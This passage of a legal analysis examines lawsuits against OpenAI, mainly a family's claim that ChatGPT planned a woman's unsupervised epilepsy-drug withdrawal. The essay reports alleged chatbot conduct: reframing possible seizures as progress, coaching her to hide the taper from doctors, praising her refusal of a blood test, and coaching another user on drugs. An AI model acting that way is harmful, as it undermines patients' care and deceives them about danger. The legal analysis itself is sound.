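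This defence is stronger against the parents' request for a court order than against their request for money, because an order would restrict what ChatGPT may tell other users. An order to avoid the topic of drug withdrawal altogether would also keep accurate information from adults who wanted it. An order to direct users to urgent care when they report dangerous symptoms would interfere with much less speech, and it is close to the safer design on which the family's best product claim is based.

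## The view that a chatbot giving medical advice owes a professional's duty of care

The tapering schedule is the weakest part of the parents' product claim, because courts tend to treat a schedule as information, but it becomes some of their best evidence if writing one for a patient counts legally as a doctor's work. On this view, a system that takes in a person's diagnosis, prescription and symptoms and returns a personal medication plan should meet the standard of the people who normally write such plans. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, says in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that if ChatGPT were a physician, "it would be guilty of medical malpractice".

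Malpractice is negligence by a professional, so the parents must show that OpenAI owed their daughter a duty of care and then persuade the court to judge the advice by a doctor's standard. If the court accepted only the first point, the company could be held liable only for ordinary negligence.

### How a duty of care arises in California

California's general rule, in section 1714 of its Civil Code, is that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the state's Supreme Court applied the rule to a woman who knew her bathroom tap had a cracked handle and did not warn a guest, who cut the tendons and nerves of his hand on it. Older law had made a host's duty depend on whether the visitor was a guest, a customer or a trespasser. The court abandoned those categories and listed the considerations that could justify an exception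 to the general rule.

These factors are the foreseeability of harm, the certainty of the plaintiff's injury, the closeness of the connection between the conduct and the injury, the moral blame for the conduct, the policy of preventing future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and the availability and cost of insurance. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), the same court told judges to weigh them for a whole category of conduct rather than for one accident. The San Francisco judge would therefore ask whether companies that offer chatbots to the public should be exempt from the duty of ordinary care when the chatbots give individual health advice.

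The harm is foreseeable, which supports a duty of care, since OpenAI can expect that patients will ask about their medicines and that some wrong answers will injure them. A duty would also give developers a reason to look for dangerous answers before a patient receives one.

The closeness of the connection is harder for the parents to show, because Wan read the answers and then reduced the medicine herself. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, crashed into a family's car and killed their five-year-old daughter. A California appeals court held that Apple owed the family no duty to disable the app on the road, partly because the link between the phone's design and the crash was too remote. Wan's parents can answer that ChatGPT allegedly told their daughter to reduce the medicine, which they say killed her, while Apple never told the driver to make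 the call.

The burden on the company would depend on how the court defines the duty. Ordinary care would mean something like testing the model on medical conversations and correcting the failures found. A duty to perform as a competent doctor in every conversation about health would be much more demanding, and a company might respond by withdrawing answers that people use safely. Insurance would also be difficult, because insurers can price a neurologist's risk from decades of claims but have almost no such record for chatbots. The *Rowland* factors thus support a duty of ordinary care fairly well, but a doctor's standard much less.

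A duty can also arise when someone who had no obligation to help begins to do so. California takes this rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. It applies to anyone, paid or unpaid, who takes on services they should recognise as necessary for someone else's protection and then performs them carelessly. The carelessness must either increase the danger or cause harm because the other person relied on the help. For example, a neighbour has no duty to drive a patient to dialysis, but if she takes on the job and he gives up his usual taxi, she has to use reasonable care.

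Wan's reliance is clear from the chat history, but what OpenAI undertook is less clear. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the safety of silicone for the implants' manufacturer. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim because Dow Chemical had never undertaken to make the implants safe. OpenAI can argue that it undertook only to supply a general-purpose program, and that it told users not to treat the program as medical care. The parents can reply that the program took on much more when it planned the withdrawal, revised the plan and interpreted her symptoms, and that OpenAI built it to respond this way.

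### How a doctor's standard differs from ordinary care

Jurors can usually judge ordinary care from their own experience. Few of them know what a competent doctor would do, so the plaintiff in a malpractice case normally needs a doctor to testify. The law compares a specialist with other specialists. But California treats failures of ordinary care and professional care as the same kind of negligence. In *Flowers v. Torrance Memorial Hospital* (1994), its Supreme Court described professional care as ordinary care exercised in professional circumstances.

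Poolos called such a withdrawal malpractice, 凤凰网科技 reports, which is the kind of testimony the parents need. He knew Wan's history and specializes in her illness, so his opinion carries weight, but he gave it to a newspaper, not under oath. OpenAI could also argue that he has an interest in the case, because Wan was his patient and a jury might ask whether her clinicians missed something. The parents would do well to find a neurologist who never treated her.

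Another objection is that Poolos was describing a doctor with access to Wan's records, while ChatGPT had only what she typed. This probably does not help the company much, because missing information does not make guessing acceptable. A competent doctor who received the same messages from a stranger with epilepsy would have declined to write a schedule and sent her back to the clinic that was treating her.

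Wan declined a blood test on 29 January, and ChatGPT allegedly praised her for it. Her refusal shows how much the choice of standard could matter. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), a patient declined a smear test for cervical cancer more than once, and her doctor never explained the danger of going without it. She died of the disease. The California Supreme Court held that a doctor's duty to inform patients includes explaining the important risks of refusing a recommended test. A friend who heard that Wan had declined her blood test would have had no such duty. A court would have to extend *Truman* somewhat to cover her case, because the clinic, not ChatGPT, had recommended the test.

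A professional standard can protect a defendant too. A doctor who follows accepted practice is not negligent merely because the treatment fails, or because a jury would have preferred more caution. If respectable neurologists disagreed about a medicine, OpenAI could rely on those who supported the chatbot's answer. But OpenAI would not benefit from California's cap on damages for grief and suffering in malpractice suits, which covers only licensed providers.

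A person without a licence can also be held to a doctor's standard. Under the Restatement, anyone who undertakes to provide a profession's services must show the skill normal in that profession, unless they have represented that they have less. OpenAI can point to that exception. *AI in Medicine* (2023), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, reproduces an early reply in which ChatGPT, asked whether it was a medical device, denied being "designed or certified to diagnose, treat, or provide medical advice". Wan's parents can argue that a general denial counts for little against weeks of specific instructions, particularly when the chatbot also told her that doctors' advice might not serve her best.

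### What the ban on unlicensed practice forbids

Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code makes the unlicensed practice of medicine a crime, whether the patient's condition is physical or mental. Offenders can face imprisonment and a fine of up to $10,000. District attorneys prosecute, and the Medical Board of California, which licenses doctors, investigates complaints and can ask a court to order a person to stop. A similar law covers psychology and is presumably the basis of the parents' claim of unlawful practice.

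The ban's literal wording would cover a grandmother who treats a cold, so another section exempts family remedies and help in emergencies. A further exception, more relevant to Wan's case, lets homeopaths and other alternative practitioners work without a medical licence if they tell clients in writing that they are not licensed physicians and the clients sign to acknowledge it. They lose this protection if they recommend that a client stop taking a medicine that a licensed practitioner prescribed. The exception was not written with software in mind, but it indicates that California's lawmakers regarded advice to stop a prescription as unusually dangerous, even from someone who admits to not being a doctor.

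The ban does not expressly give an injured patient a right to sue. Plaintiffs usually get around this with negligence per se, a rule under which a court presumes carelessness from the breach of a safety law. The law must have been meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of injury that occurred, and the breach must have caused the injury. Section 2052 plainly protects patients, but proving that the breach caused the death is harder.

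The classic case is *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), from New York, in which a woman became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor with no medical licence. The state's highest court held that the missing licence did not by itself prove negligence, because a licence would not have made the same treatment any safer. She had to prove that the treatment fell below the standard of the doctors whose work he had claimed to do. California courts do not have to follow the decision, and New York later changed its own rule by statute, but the reasoning is persuasive. The missing licence is therefore unlikely to make much difference to the negligence claim by Wan's parents, who would still have to prove that no competent doctor would have given ChatGPT's advice.

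### What AB 489 forbids

AB 489, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using legally protected titles, such as "M.D.", in a system's advertising or functions to suggest a health licence that does not exist. They also may not use words that imply that a licensed human is providing the system's advice or assessments. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation.

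AB 489 does not settle the central question in the Wan case, because a chatbot can give disastrous medical advice without posing as a licensed person. Wan, a machine-learning engineer, knew that she was talking to a program. The phrase "self-initiated dosage adjustment" resembles clinical language, but it is not a title and does not imply that a doctor wrote it. Unless the chat history contains something more explicit, the law would be a poor basis for her parents' claim.

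Licensing boards, such as the Medical Board, enforce AB 489 and can seek court orders. The law does not expressly let users sue, whereas SB 243, a law on companion chatbots from the same legislative session, does. Users may still be able to rely on AB 489 indirectly through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over business practices that other laws make illegal. They must have lost money or property, and a subscription fee might count. They could obtain a refund or a court order changing how OpenAI presents ChatGPT, but not damages for an injury or a death.

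### Other suits that use the theory

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT in 2023 for homework and computer problems, and later asked it about drugs. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), his parents allege that ChatGPT refused such questions until an updated model began coaching him in 2024. They say it recommended drugs to suit the experience he wanted, contrary to the safety measures OpenAI uses to assess its own models. Tech Justice Law reports that they also allege that, on the day he died, ChatGPT failed to recognise physical signs that he was dying and did not tell him to get medical help.

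The complaint describes GPT-4o as both an unlicensed medical adviser and a "drug coach", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*. The second description seems closer to the facts, because Nelson was not asking how to treat an illness, and helping a patient get high is not part of any doctor's practice. The alleged answers would still fall below a doctor's standard, but they would also fall below the standard expected of any sensible adult, so his parents may not need the professional theory.

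Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, alleges in his lawsuit that for six weeks in 2025 ChatGPT attributed the symptoms of blood clots in his lungs to something else. It allegedly advised him to rest in a recliner for his dizzy spells. Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* reports his allegation that ChatGPT told him the dizziness would become urgent only after several more episodes. In July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lung, and nearly died. One of his doctors allegedly said that sitting still for long periods had caused it. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports more cautiously that doctors thought immobility had probably made the clots worse.

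Winters's suit is the closest of these to an ordinary malpractice case, since missed diagnoses are among the most common reasons patients sue doctors. His lawyers want courts to hold chatbots to a licensed physician's standard. The Next Web, citing the news site Futurism, called the suit the first of its kind, although Nelson's parents had accused ChatGPT of unlicensed practice two months earlier. The suit also resembles Wan's in that, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, ChatGPT first told Winters to see a physician, then dropped that advice in later conversations and offered him a diagnosis and treatment.

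David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that he was in hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began to consult ChatGPT. He says that it helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to disregard his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. Choosing a drug and a dose is close to the ordinary meaning of prescribing, so his account fits the ban on unlicensed practice well. It may be harder to show that the advice caused the injury, because a mental health crisis can start first and lead the person to seek advice.

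| Plaintiff or user | Suit | Place and date of the harm | Claims that news reports and lawyers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Nelson | Filed 12 May 2026, San Francisco | Student in California, died May 2025 | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death, unfair competition, AI that implies a medical licence |
| Scott Winters | Filed 22 July 2026, San Francisco | Florida, July 2025 | Eight claims, including negligence, product liability, negligent undertaking, unfair competition and invasion of privacy |
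| David Rosenthal | Reported 16 October 2026 | Washington, 2025 | Breach of California law through unlicensed medical advice |
| Bowen Wan | Filed 27 October 2026, San Francisco | Seattle, February 2026 | Eight claims, including negligence through unlawful practice of medicine and psychology, product liability, failure to warn and wrongful death |

None of these suits appears to have produced a ruling on the professional-duty theory by early December 2026. OpenAI's reply to Nelson's parents was much like its later reply to Wan's.

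Nelson died seven months before AB 489 took effect, so his parents can hardly claim that OpenAI was violating it when ChatGPT advised him. They may have a better argument about how ChatGPT behaves now, because they are also asking the court to make OpenAI pause its health products. Only Wan's withdrawal plan, which her parents date to 16 January 2026, came after the law took effect.

The older ban is hard to apply here because section 2052 refers to treating the sick "in this state", and Winters and Wan were both elsewhere. States generally treat medicine as practised where the patient is, so a doctor in San Francisco usually needs a Washington licence to treat someone in Seattle by video. Wan's parents can argue that OpenAI designed and ran ChatGPT from California. They could also rely on Washington's own law, under which practising medicine includes offering to "advise" on a disease by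 any means. But Washington courts generally treat the breach of a statute only as evidence of negligence, so a jury could find that OpenAI had practised medicine unlawfully but had still taken reasonable care.

### Whether there was a doctor-patient relationship

OpenAI's most direct answer is that it never agreed to act as a doctor. In his response to the Winters suit, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice*, Pusateri said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for diagnosis or treatment.

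California law gives this view some support. In *Rainer v. Grossman* (1973), a professor at a medical seminar recommended surgery for a patient he had never met. The patient later sued him, and an appeals court held that he owed her no duty because they had no professional relationship. He had been speaking to her doctor, who remained free to ignore his advice.

Wan exchanged messages with ChatGPT over weeks about her own prescription. Courts can infer a doctor-patient relationship from conduct, without a contract or a fee, and a human doctor who had answered her messages in the same way would struggle to deny having one. Some courts no longer require that relationship. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), Minnesota's Supreme Court allowed a malpractice claim against a hospital doctor who had advised a nurse practitioner by telephone and never dealt with the patient. The court allowed it because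 he could foresee that the patient would come to harm if his advice was careless.

Both replies concern doctors, and a judge may hesitate to infer a professional relationship with a company that does not belong to a profession. Without a doctor-patient relationship, Wan's parents would lose the argument for a doctor's standard, but OpenAI could still owe a duty of ordinary care under section 1714. A jury applying that lower standard could ask whether a careful company would let its program tell a person with epilepsy to ignore possible seizures.

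### Whether the answers were information or advice

Nobody needs a licence to publish a medical textbook or to read one. A doctor writing on Doximity, a professional network for physicians, points out that people have always been free to go to a library and convince themselves that they have any disease in the book. The writer asks what would follow from closing off chatbots, which they consider a more effective way to find things out. This is a serious concern for people who cannot easily see a doctor, and it is a good reason not to treat every answer about a medicine as medical practice.

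The law has drawn a similar line for financial advice. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not have to register as an adviser, because he sent the same commentary to every subscriber. Justice Byron White, writing separately, said that a professional "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercises judgement for that client's circumstances. An explanation of what lamotrigine does would resemble the newsletter, but adjusting Bowen Wan's schedule after she described her symptoms fits White's description of professional work.

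Personal advice may still have some constitutional protection. In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that Texas could not punish Ronald Hines, a veterinarian, for advising pet owners by email without examining their animals. Hines held a licence, however, and nobody had accused him of injuring an animal. The ruling suggests that courts may reject state laws that prohibit individual advice before any harm occurs, but it is less useful to a defendant whose advice allegedly killed someone.

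The line between general and individual advice is hard to apply to a chatbot because users supply personal facts without thinking about it. A question about side effects becomes individual once the user adds that she has epilepsy and an interview next week. A workable test would apply the professional standard only when the answer tells the user what her own symptoms mean or how to change her own treatment.

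### Whether software can break a licensing law

The argument that only a person can practise medicine has some support, because lawmakers wrote the licensing laws for human practitioners. OpenAI could add that the Legislature would not have needed AB 489 if existing rules already covered AI. But AB 489 extends rules about titles and implied licences, and lawmakers can fill a gap in those rules without deciding that AI may freely diagnose and treat people.

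Like chatbots, corporations cannot hold medical licences. California generally prohibits them from practising medicine because it does not want commercial owners to control clinical decisions. By the same reasoning, anyone who cannot qualify for a licence should stay out of medical practice and is not exempt from its rules. In any event, the defendants in the Wan case are companies and a human executive. Since January 2026, another California law has barred AI developers from arguing in their defence that a system caused harm autonomously.

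This reply is awkward for the plaintiffs because if software can never obtain a licence, and interpreting one person's symptoms is medical practice, then a chatbot breaks the law even when it correctly tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A prosecutor could decline to bring such a case, but a company could not safely rely on that when building a product. Negligence law can address dangerous advice without outlawing good advice, since a plaintiff has to prove that the advice was careless and caused an injury.

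## The case against holding the company liable

There is a serious case that OpenAI should not have to pay for what followed, even if ChatGPT's advice was careless. The first argument is that Bowen Wan was an adult deciding on her own treatment.

In California, adults who are capable of deciding may refuse medical treatment, even when refusing will probably kill them. In *Thor v. Superior Court* (1993), a prison doctor wanted to feed and medicate a paralysed inmate through a tube against his will, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the man's right to refuse. If a patient may stop a medicine, she may also look for information about stopping it, in a library or from a chatbot, and the decision is still hers when a company's chatbot answers her questions.

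Wan could have asked her specialist. He knew her history, and she had already seen him decline a request for medical reasons. She proposed the reduction herself, kept it from her doctors and turned down a blood test that might have revealed it. Her repeated worries suggest that she understood the danger, and as a machine-learning engineer she probably knew better than most users that a chatbot can be wrong.

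California's courts have also been reluctant to hold people without medical training liable for the decisions of those who confide in them. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. The judges feared that such a duty would stifle unpaid and religious counselling and might discourage people from seeking help.

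OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is closer to a pastor than to a neurologist. But the pastors were accused of failing to refer the young man to someone else, while Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT planned the withdrawal and argued against her doctors. OpenAI is also a business, so a court has less reason to worry about discouraging volunteers.

The main reply to the argument from autonomy is that a free choice depends on accurate information. In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), the California Supreme Court required doctors to explain a treatment's risks because patients cannot decide sensibly without knowing them. ChatGPT allegedly told Wan that possible seizures were signs of progress. If so, she did not accept the danger of an unsupervised withdrawal in those last weeks, because the chatbot she relied on kept telling her there was no danger.

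The argument about Wan's secrecy is open to a similar reply. Her parents allege that ChatGPT coached her to hide the taper and praised her for declining the test. If a jury accepts this, OpenAI would be blaming her for following the advice at issue in the lawsuit. But ChatGPT seems to have encouraged an inclination she already had. During the antidepressant episode, she had asked whether she could cut up her pills without telling Poolos, and she told the chatbot that she distrusted doctors.

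Wan had also told ChatGPT about her epilepsy, her isolation and the deadline for finding work. These facts made her unusually likely to come to harm and to want reassurance. A stranger who answers a question about medicines may know nothing about the person asking, but ChatGPT had these facts, which makes it harder for OpenAI to treat her as an ordinary adult weighing up information.

### How comparative fault would divide the blame

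Until 1975, plaintiffs in California recovered nothing if their own carelessness had contributed to their injury. The state's Supreme Court changed this in *Li v. Yellow Cab*, in which a woman turned across the road in front of a speeding taxi. Both drivers had been careless, and the court decided that her damages should be reduced in proportion to her share of the fault, a rule known as comparative fault.

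The court extended the rule to defective products in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). A man died when his car door opened in a crash and he was thrown out. His family blamed the door latch, and the company replied that he had been drunk and had not worn his seat belt. The court held that a driver's fault could reduce his family's award even though the manufacturer could be liable without having been careless. Wan's fault could therefore reduce her parents' award on both their negligence claim and their product claim.

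Suppose a jury values the parents' loss of their daughter's companionship at $1,000,000 and finds Wan 40 per cent at fault and OpenAI 60 per cent. The judge would subtract $400,000, and OpenAI would pay $600,000. If the jury put Wan's share at 90 per cent, OpenAI would still pay $100,000. Some states give nothing to a plaintiff who bears half or more of the blame, but California has no such limit, and neither does Washington, where Wan lived.

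Comparative fault is therefore a better argument for reducing an award than for denying one. To avoid paying anything on this ground, OpenAI would have to show that Wan's decision was so independent of ChatGPT that the company was not a legal cause of her death. That would be difficult, because courts generally do not let a defendant escape liability when someone reacts to its conduct in a foreseeable way, and following advice is a very foreseeable reaction to receiving it.

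The percentage of fault assigned to Wan would depend partly on whether the court treats ChatGPT as a professional adviser. Juries rarely blame patients for believing their doctors. If ChatGPT was only a general-purpose program, Wan's decision to trust it over a specialist looks less reasonable.

How much a jury blames Wan might also depend on timing. She was making a plan in mid-January, but by early February she was having trouble reading and had gaps in her awareness. A jury may hesitate to blame someone in that condition for misjudging her symptoms. It could still blame her for starting the plan, although by then ChatGPT had allegedly endorsed the idea and written the schedule.

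### What OpenAI argued in *Raine*

OpenAI does not appear to have filed an answer to the Wan complaint by early December 2026. The best guide to its likely defence is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had begun using ChatGPT for homework and later told it about suicidal thoughts. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that the Raines allege the chatbot helped Adam plan his death and advised him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt.

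In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Claims Journal (2025). Adam had told the chatbot that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted, and that, by his own account, he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and they had ignored him. PC Gamer reported that the company also argued he had broken the terms of use. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to "find fault in everyone else".

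The figure of 100 referrals is significant evidence for OpenAI because it contradicts the impression that ChatGPT never offered help. But its value depends on when the referrals came and what ChatGPT wrote next. Arshad reports that the complaint cites 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, and the Raines say that ChatGPT often offered no crisis resources. These counts measure different things, so they can't be combined into a rate of good answers. A patient could receive 100 sensible referrals and still be harmed by a few messages that undermined them.

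The argument about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts can also work against OpenAI. The company learned about them from his messages to ChatGPT, which show that the system had information about his vulnerability. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content without ending the conversation. There is no public evidence that any system flagged Wan's messages, and her lawyers would need OpenAI's internal records to find out whether one did.

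The Raine defence fits Wan's case only in part. Wan wanted to speak more fluently in job interviews, not to harm herself, and she was asking about her health, a subject on which OpenAI says ChatGPT can be useful. OpenAI could still point out that ChatGPT sometimes advised her to see a doctor. It could also argue that she already had epilepsy, which could have killed her anyway, but that is a medical question about the cause of her death.

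The table separates what OpenAI has said about Wan from what it has argued elsewhere.

| Argument | In Wan's case | In other cases |
|---|---|---|
| The model is no longer available and newer ones do better | Made by OpenAI's spokesman | The company also told reporters that Sam Nelson had used an older model |
| ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care | Made by OpenAI's spokesman | Made in response to the Nelson and Winters suits |
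| ChatGPT did not cause the death | Inferred | Made in the *Raine* answer |
| The user was already at risk, and ChatGPT recommended help many times | Inferred | Made in the *Raine* answer |
| The user broke the terms of use | Inferred | Made in the *Raine* answer |
| OpenAI could not have known of the danger and had no duty to warn | Inferred | Made in the Florida State University case, as Law360 reports |
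| Section 230 bars the claims | Inferred | Raised in the *Raine* answer, according to news reports at the time |

OpenAI has not publicly argued that Wan was partly at fault or that she was exercising her right to refuse treatment. Both arguments follow from California law and the facts of her case, and a defence lawyer would probably consider them, but a company may not want to be seen blaming a woman who died.

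OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines had quoted selected parts of their son's chats without enough context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, which keeps them from the public. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. The objection is reasonable in general, because lawyers for both sides pick the messages that suit them. It may be weaker in Wan's case because The New York Times read her whole chat history, although its reporters also had to choose what to quote.

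In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together twelve cases, including *Raine*, in the proceeding that Wan's case later joined. OpenAI had supported coordinating the cases, but the Raines had opposed it. Later that month, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement, on the grounds that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

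In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned them against undue disagreement or delay. *Raine* does not appear to have gone to trial by early December 2026, so no jury has yet weighed OpenAI's arguments about causation or misuse.

### The argument that the model is gone

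OpenAI's main reply about Wan herself is that she used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that the company said the same about Nelson.

One purpose of liability is to make companies fix dangerous products, but OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o more than eight months before Wan's parents sued. A verdict against the company a year or two from now would concern a design that nobody can use. OpenAI could also argue that developers may become less willing to publish their improvements if plaintiffs treat each one as an admission that the previous model was unsafe.

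But liability also exists to compensate people, and retiring a product does not help those it has already injured. A carmaker that stops producing a model is still liable for crashes caused by its faulty brakes. The argument would especially favor AI companies, because lawsuits take years and their models may last only months. If retiring a model ended liability for it, companies would escape liability for almost every design before a jury could consider it.

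OpenAI's announcements of improvements are more useful as evidence of what it knew. Arshad reports that on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI promised an update to strengthen its safeguards in longer conversations. That was almost five months before Wan's parents say the taper began. On 27 February 2026, about two weeks after Wan's death, OpenAI announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

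These statements help OpenAI show that it was working on the problem. They also suggest that it knew in August 2025 that long conversations needed better safeguards, yet it kept offering GPT-4o to paying customers until February. The company can fairly reply that both announcements concerned emotional distress, not epilepsy drugs. But the two problems are similar because in both, the model has to keep warning an anxious person who keeps asking for a different answer.

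### Section 230

Section 230 would be a more complete defence, because it could end the case without a decision on whether ChatGPT was defective or OpenAI was careless. Under the 1996 law, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If a stranger had posted Wan's schedule on a health forum, her parents could have sued the stranger, but the forum would almost certainly have been immune.

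The dispute is about who counts as the creator of text that a model generates. The law treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. A service therefore loses protection for content it helped to create, even if someone else also contributed.

OpenAI can argue that a language model reworks other people's writing in response to a user's request. *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) offers some support for protecting automated rewriting. A man sued Google because an excerpt in its search results placed his name beside words about indecency with a child, which came from a different case on the same page. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune because its program had only shortened text that someone else had supplied.

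The comparison with ChatGPT is weak because Google's excerpt copied text from another website, while a language model composes new sentences. Several medical professionals had never heard of a "self-initiated dosage adjustment", so it is hard to see who else could be responsible for the phrase. Wan supplied the idea of taking less lamotrigine, but according to her parents, ChatGPT provided the schedule and attributed her symptoms to harmless causes.

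*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) also favours the parents. The company ran a roommate-matching website and required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The Ninth Circuit held that the company was not immune for those questions and answers because it had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content. OpenAI contributes far more to a ChatGPT answer than Roommates.com did to its users' profiles.

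During the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect content that AI generates. The law's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said the same. These views do not bind courts, since Gorsuch was only asking questions and judges interpret the words that Congress enacted. Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230, when it asked the court to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit. As of early December 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects chatbot output.

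Social media companies have had difficulty using Section 230 as a defence, even though they do carry other people's posts. In November 2025 the judge in California's coordinated social media cases again refused to let it block claims about harm to young users, and sent three cases towards trial, according to *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025). The judge had earlier ruled that Section 230 did bar claims based on some of the platforms' features. A judge could likewise decide that it protects some of ChatGPT's features and not others, but OpenAI would first have to identify information in Wan's conversations that came from another provider.

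### Whether liability would make companies withhold help

The argument about withheld help concerns other patients more than Wan, who had a specialist and a primary care doctor. Many people have neither, or wait months for an appointment, and a chatbot may be their only source of answers to questions about a medicine.

The risk of lawsuits gives a company a reason to withhold useful medical answers. When a chatbot helps a user understand a side effect, most of the benefit goes to the user, but the company may have to pay for the whole loss if the chatbot injures someone. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If, hypothetically, one user in a million suffered a serious injury in a week, 900 people might have grounds to sue. A cautious lawyer might conclude that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss medicines at all, and the people who lost useful answers would have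 no legal claim.

The threat of liability is already broad. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, alleging harms that include dangerous medical advice. Florida had already sued, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims at once. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits the same day, and their lawyers expect those suits to join the San Francisco proceeding. The risk of conflicting orders from several courts gives a company another reason to have its chatbot give the most restrictive answer everywhere.

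California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about prescription drugs in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988). It refused to apply strict liability for design defects because it feared that manufacturers would delay useful drugs, raise prices or leave the market. The court cited, among other examples, a nausea drug for pregnant women that its maker withdrew when insurance cost almost as much as the drug earned. OpenAI could argue for the same treatment because health information is also valuable and impossible to make perfectly safe.

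Under *Brown*, OpenAI could still face liability, because the court left drug manufacturers open to claims for negligence and failure to warn. Those manufacturers also need the Food and Drug Administration's approval before they can sell a new drug, and no comparable agency approved GPT-4o for medical advice. *Brown* may best show that a court worried about patients losing access can choose negligence over strict liability. OpenAI would then owe reasonable care, which does not require every answer to be correct.

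How much help would disappear is uncertain. A company liable only for careless answers would have an incentive to find and correct them, and to keep answering the questions it handled well. But juries can misjudge what was careless, and even a successful defence is expensive. The argument therefore has some force against very broad or unpredictable liability, but much less against a claim that ChatGPT should have stopped encouraging one patient when she described possible seizures.

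### Doctors and hospitals

OpenAI might also say that someone else should pay. Hospitals and developers are disputing who is responsible for AI in medicine. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) reports that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" over who will control AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and take responsibility for them. Anderson says that in most US states a provider who uses an AI tool remains liable if a patient is harmed, just as with any other tool.

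Hospitals object because they may have to answer for a decision their staff did not make and cannot explain. They also worry that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records. The American Medical Association, the main US doctors' organisation, argues that responsibility should match each party's ability to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. It opposes automatically placing the whole burden on doctors.

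There are signs that developers may accept part of the liability. Anderson told Tanner that Utah might divide liability among the parties involved. His example was Doctronic, a company that uses AI to renew prescriptions in a trial there and has taken out malpractice insurance. This suggests that insurers will cover at least some medical AI, so liability need not make every developer leave the field. But renewing a prescription is a much narrower task than answering anything a patient might type, and insurers may find the risk of a general-purpose chatbot far harder to price.

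The usual reasons for holding a hospital responsible do not apply to the withdrawal from lamotrigine. When a clinic uses an AI tool, it chooses the product, decides which patients the tool is suitable for and can have a doctor check the result. Nobody at Wan's clinic chose ChatGPT for her or saw its answers, and Poolos did not know about the plan, so he could not correct it.

OpenAI could still examine the appointment on 29 January. It is not publicly known whether the doctor explained the risks of declining the blood test, as *Truman* would require in California. If a jury found that the clinic had been careless, OpenAI could owe less. In California, each party at fault pays only its own share of damages for grief and lost companionship, and a jury can assign a share to someone the family did not sue. In the hypothetical $1,000,000 case, if Wan's share stayed at 40 per cent and the jury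 assigned 10 per cent to the clinic, OpenAI would pay $500,000 instead of $600,000. The company would need evidence that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which would be harder to prove because Wan kept the taper secret.

The American Medical Association's principle was a response to doctors' fear of being blamed for tools they had not built. When a patient uses ChatGPT without a doctor, only the company or the patient could be held responsible under that principle, and OpenAI was better placed than Wan to find and correct dangerous answers.

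## The view that government should set rules for AI health advice

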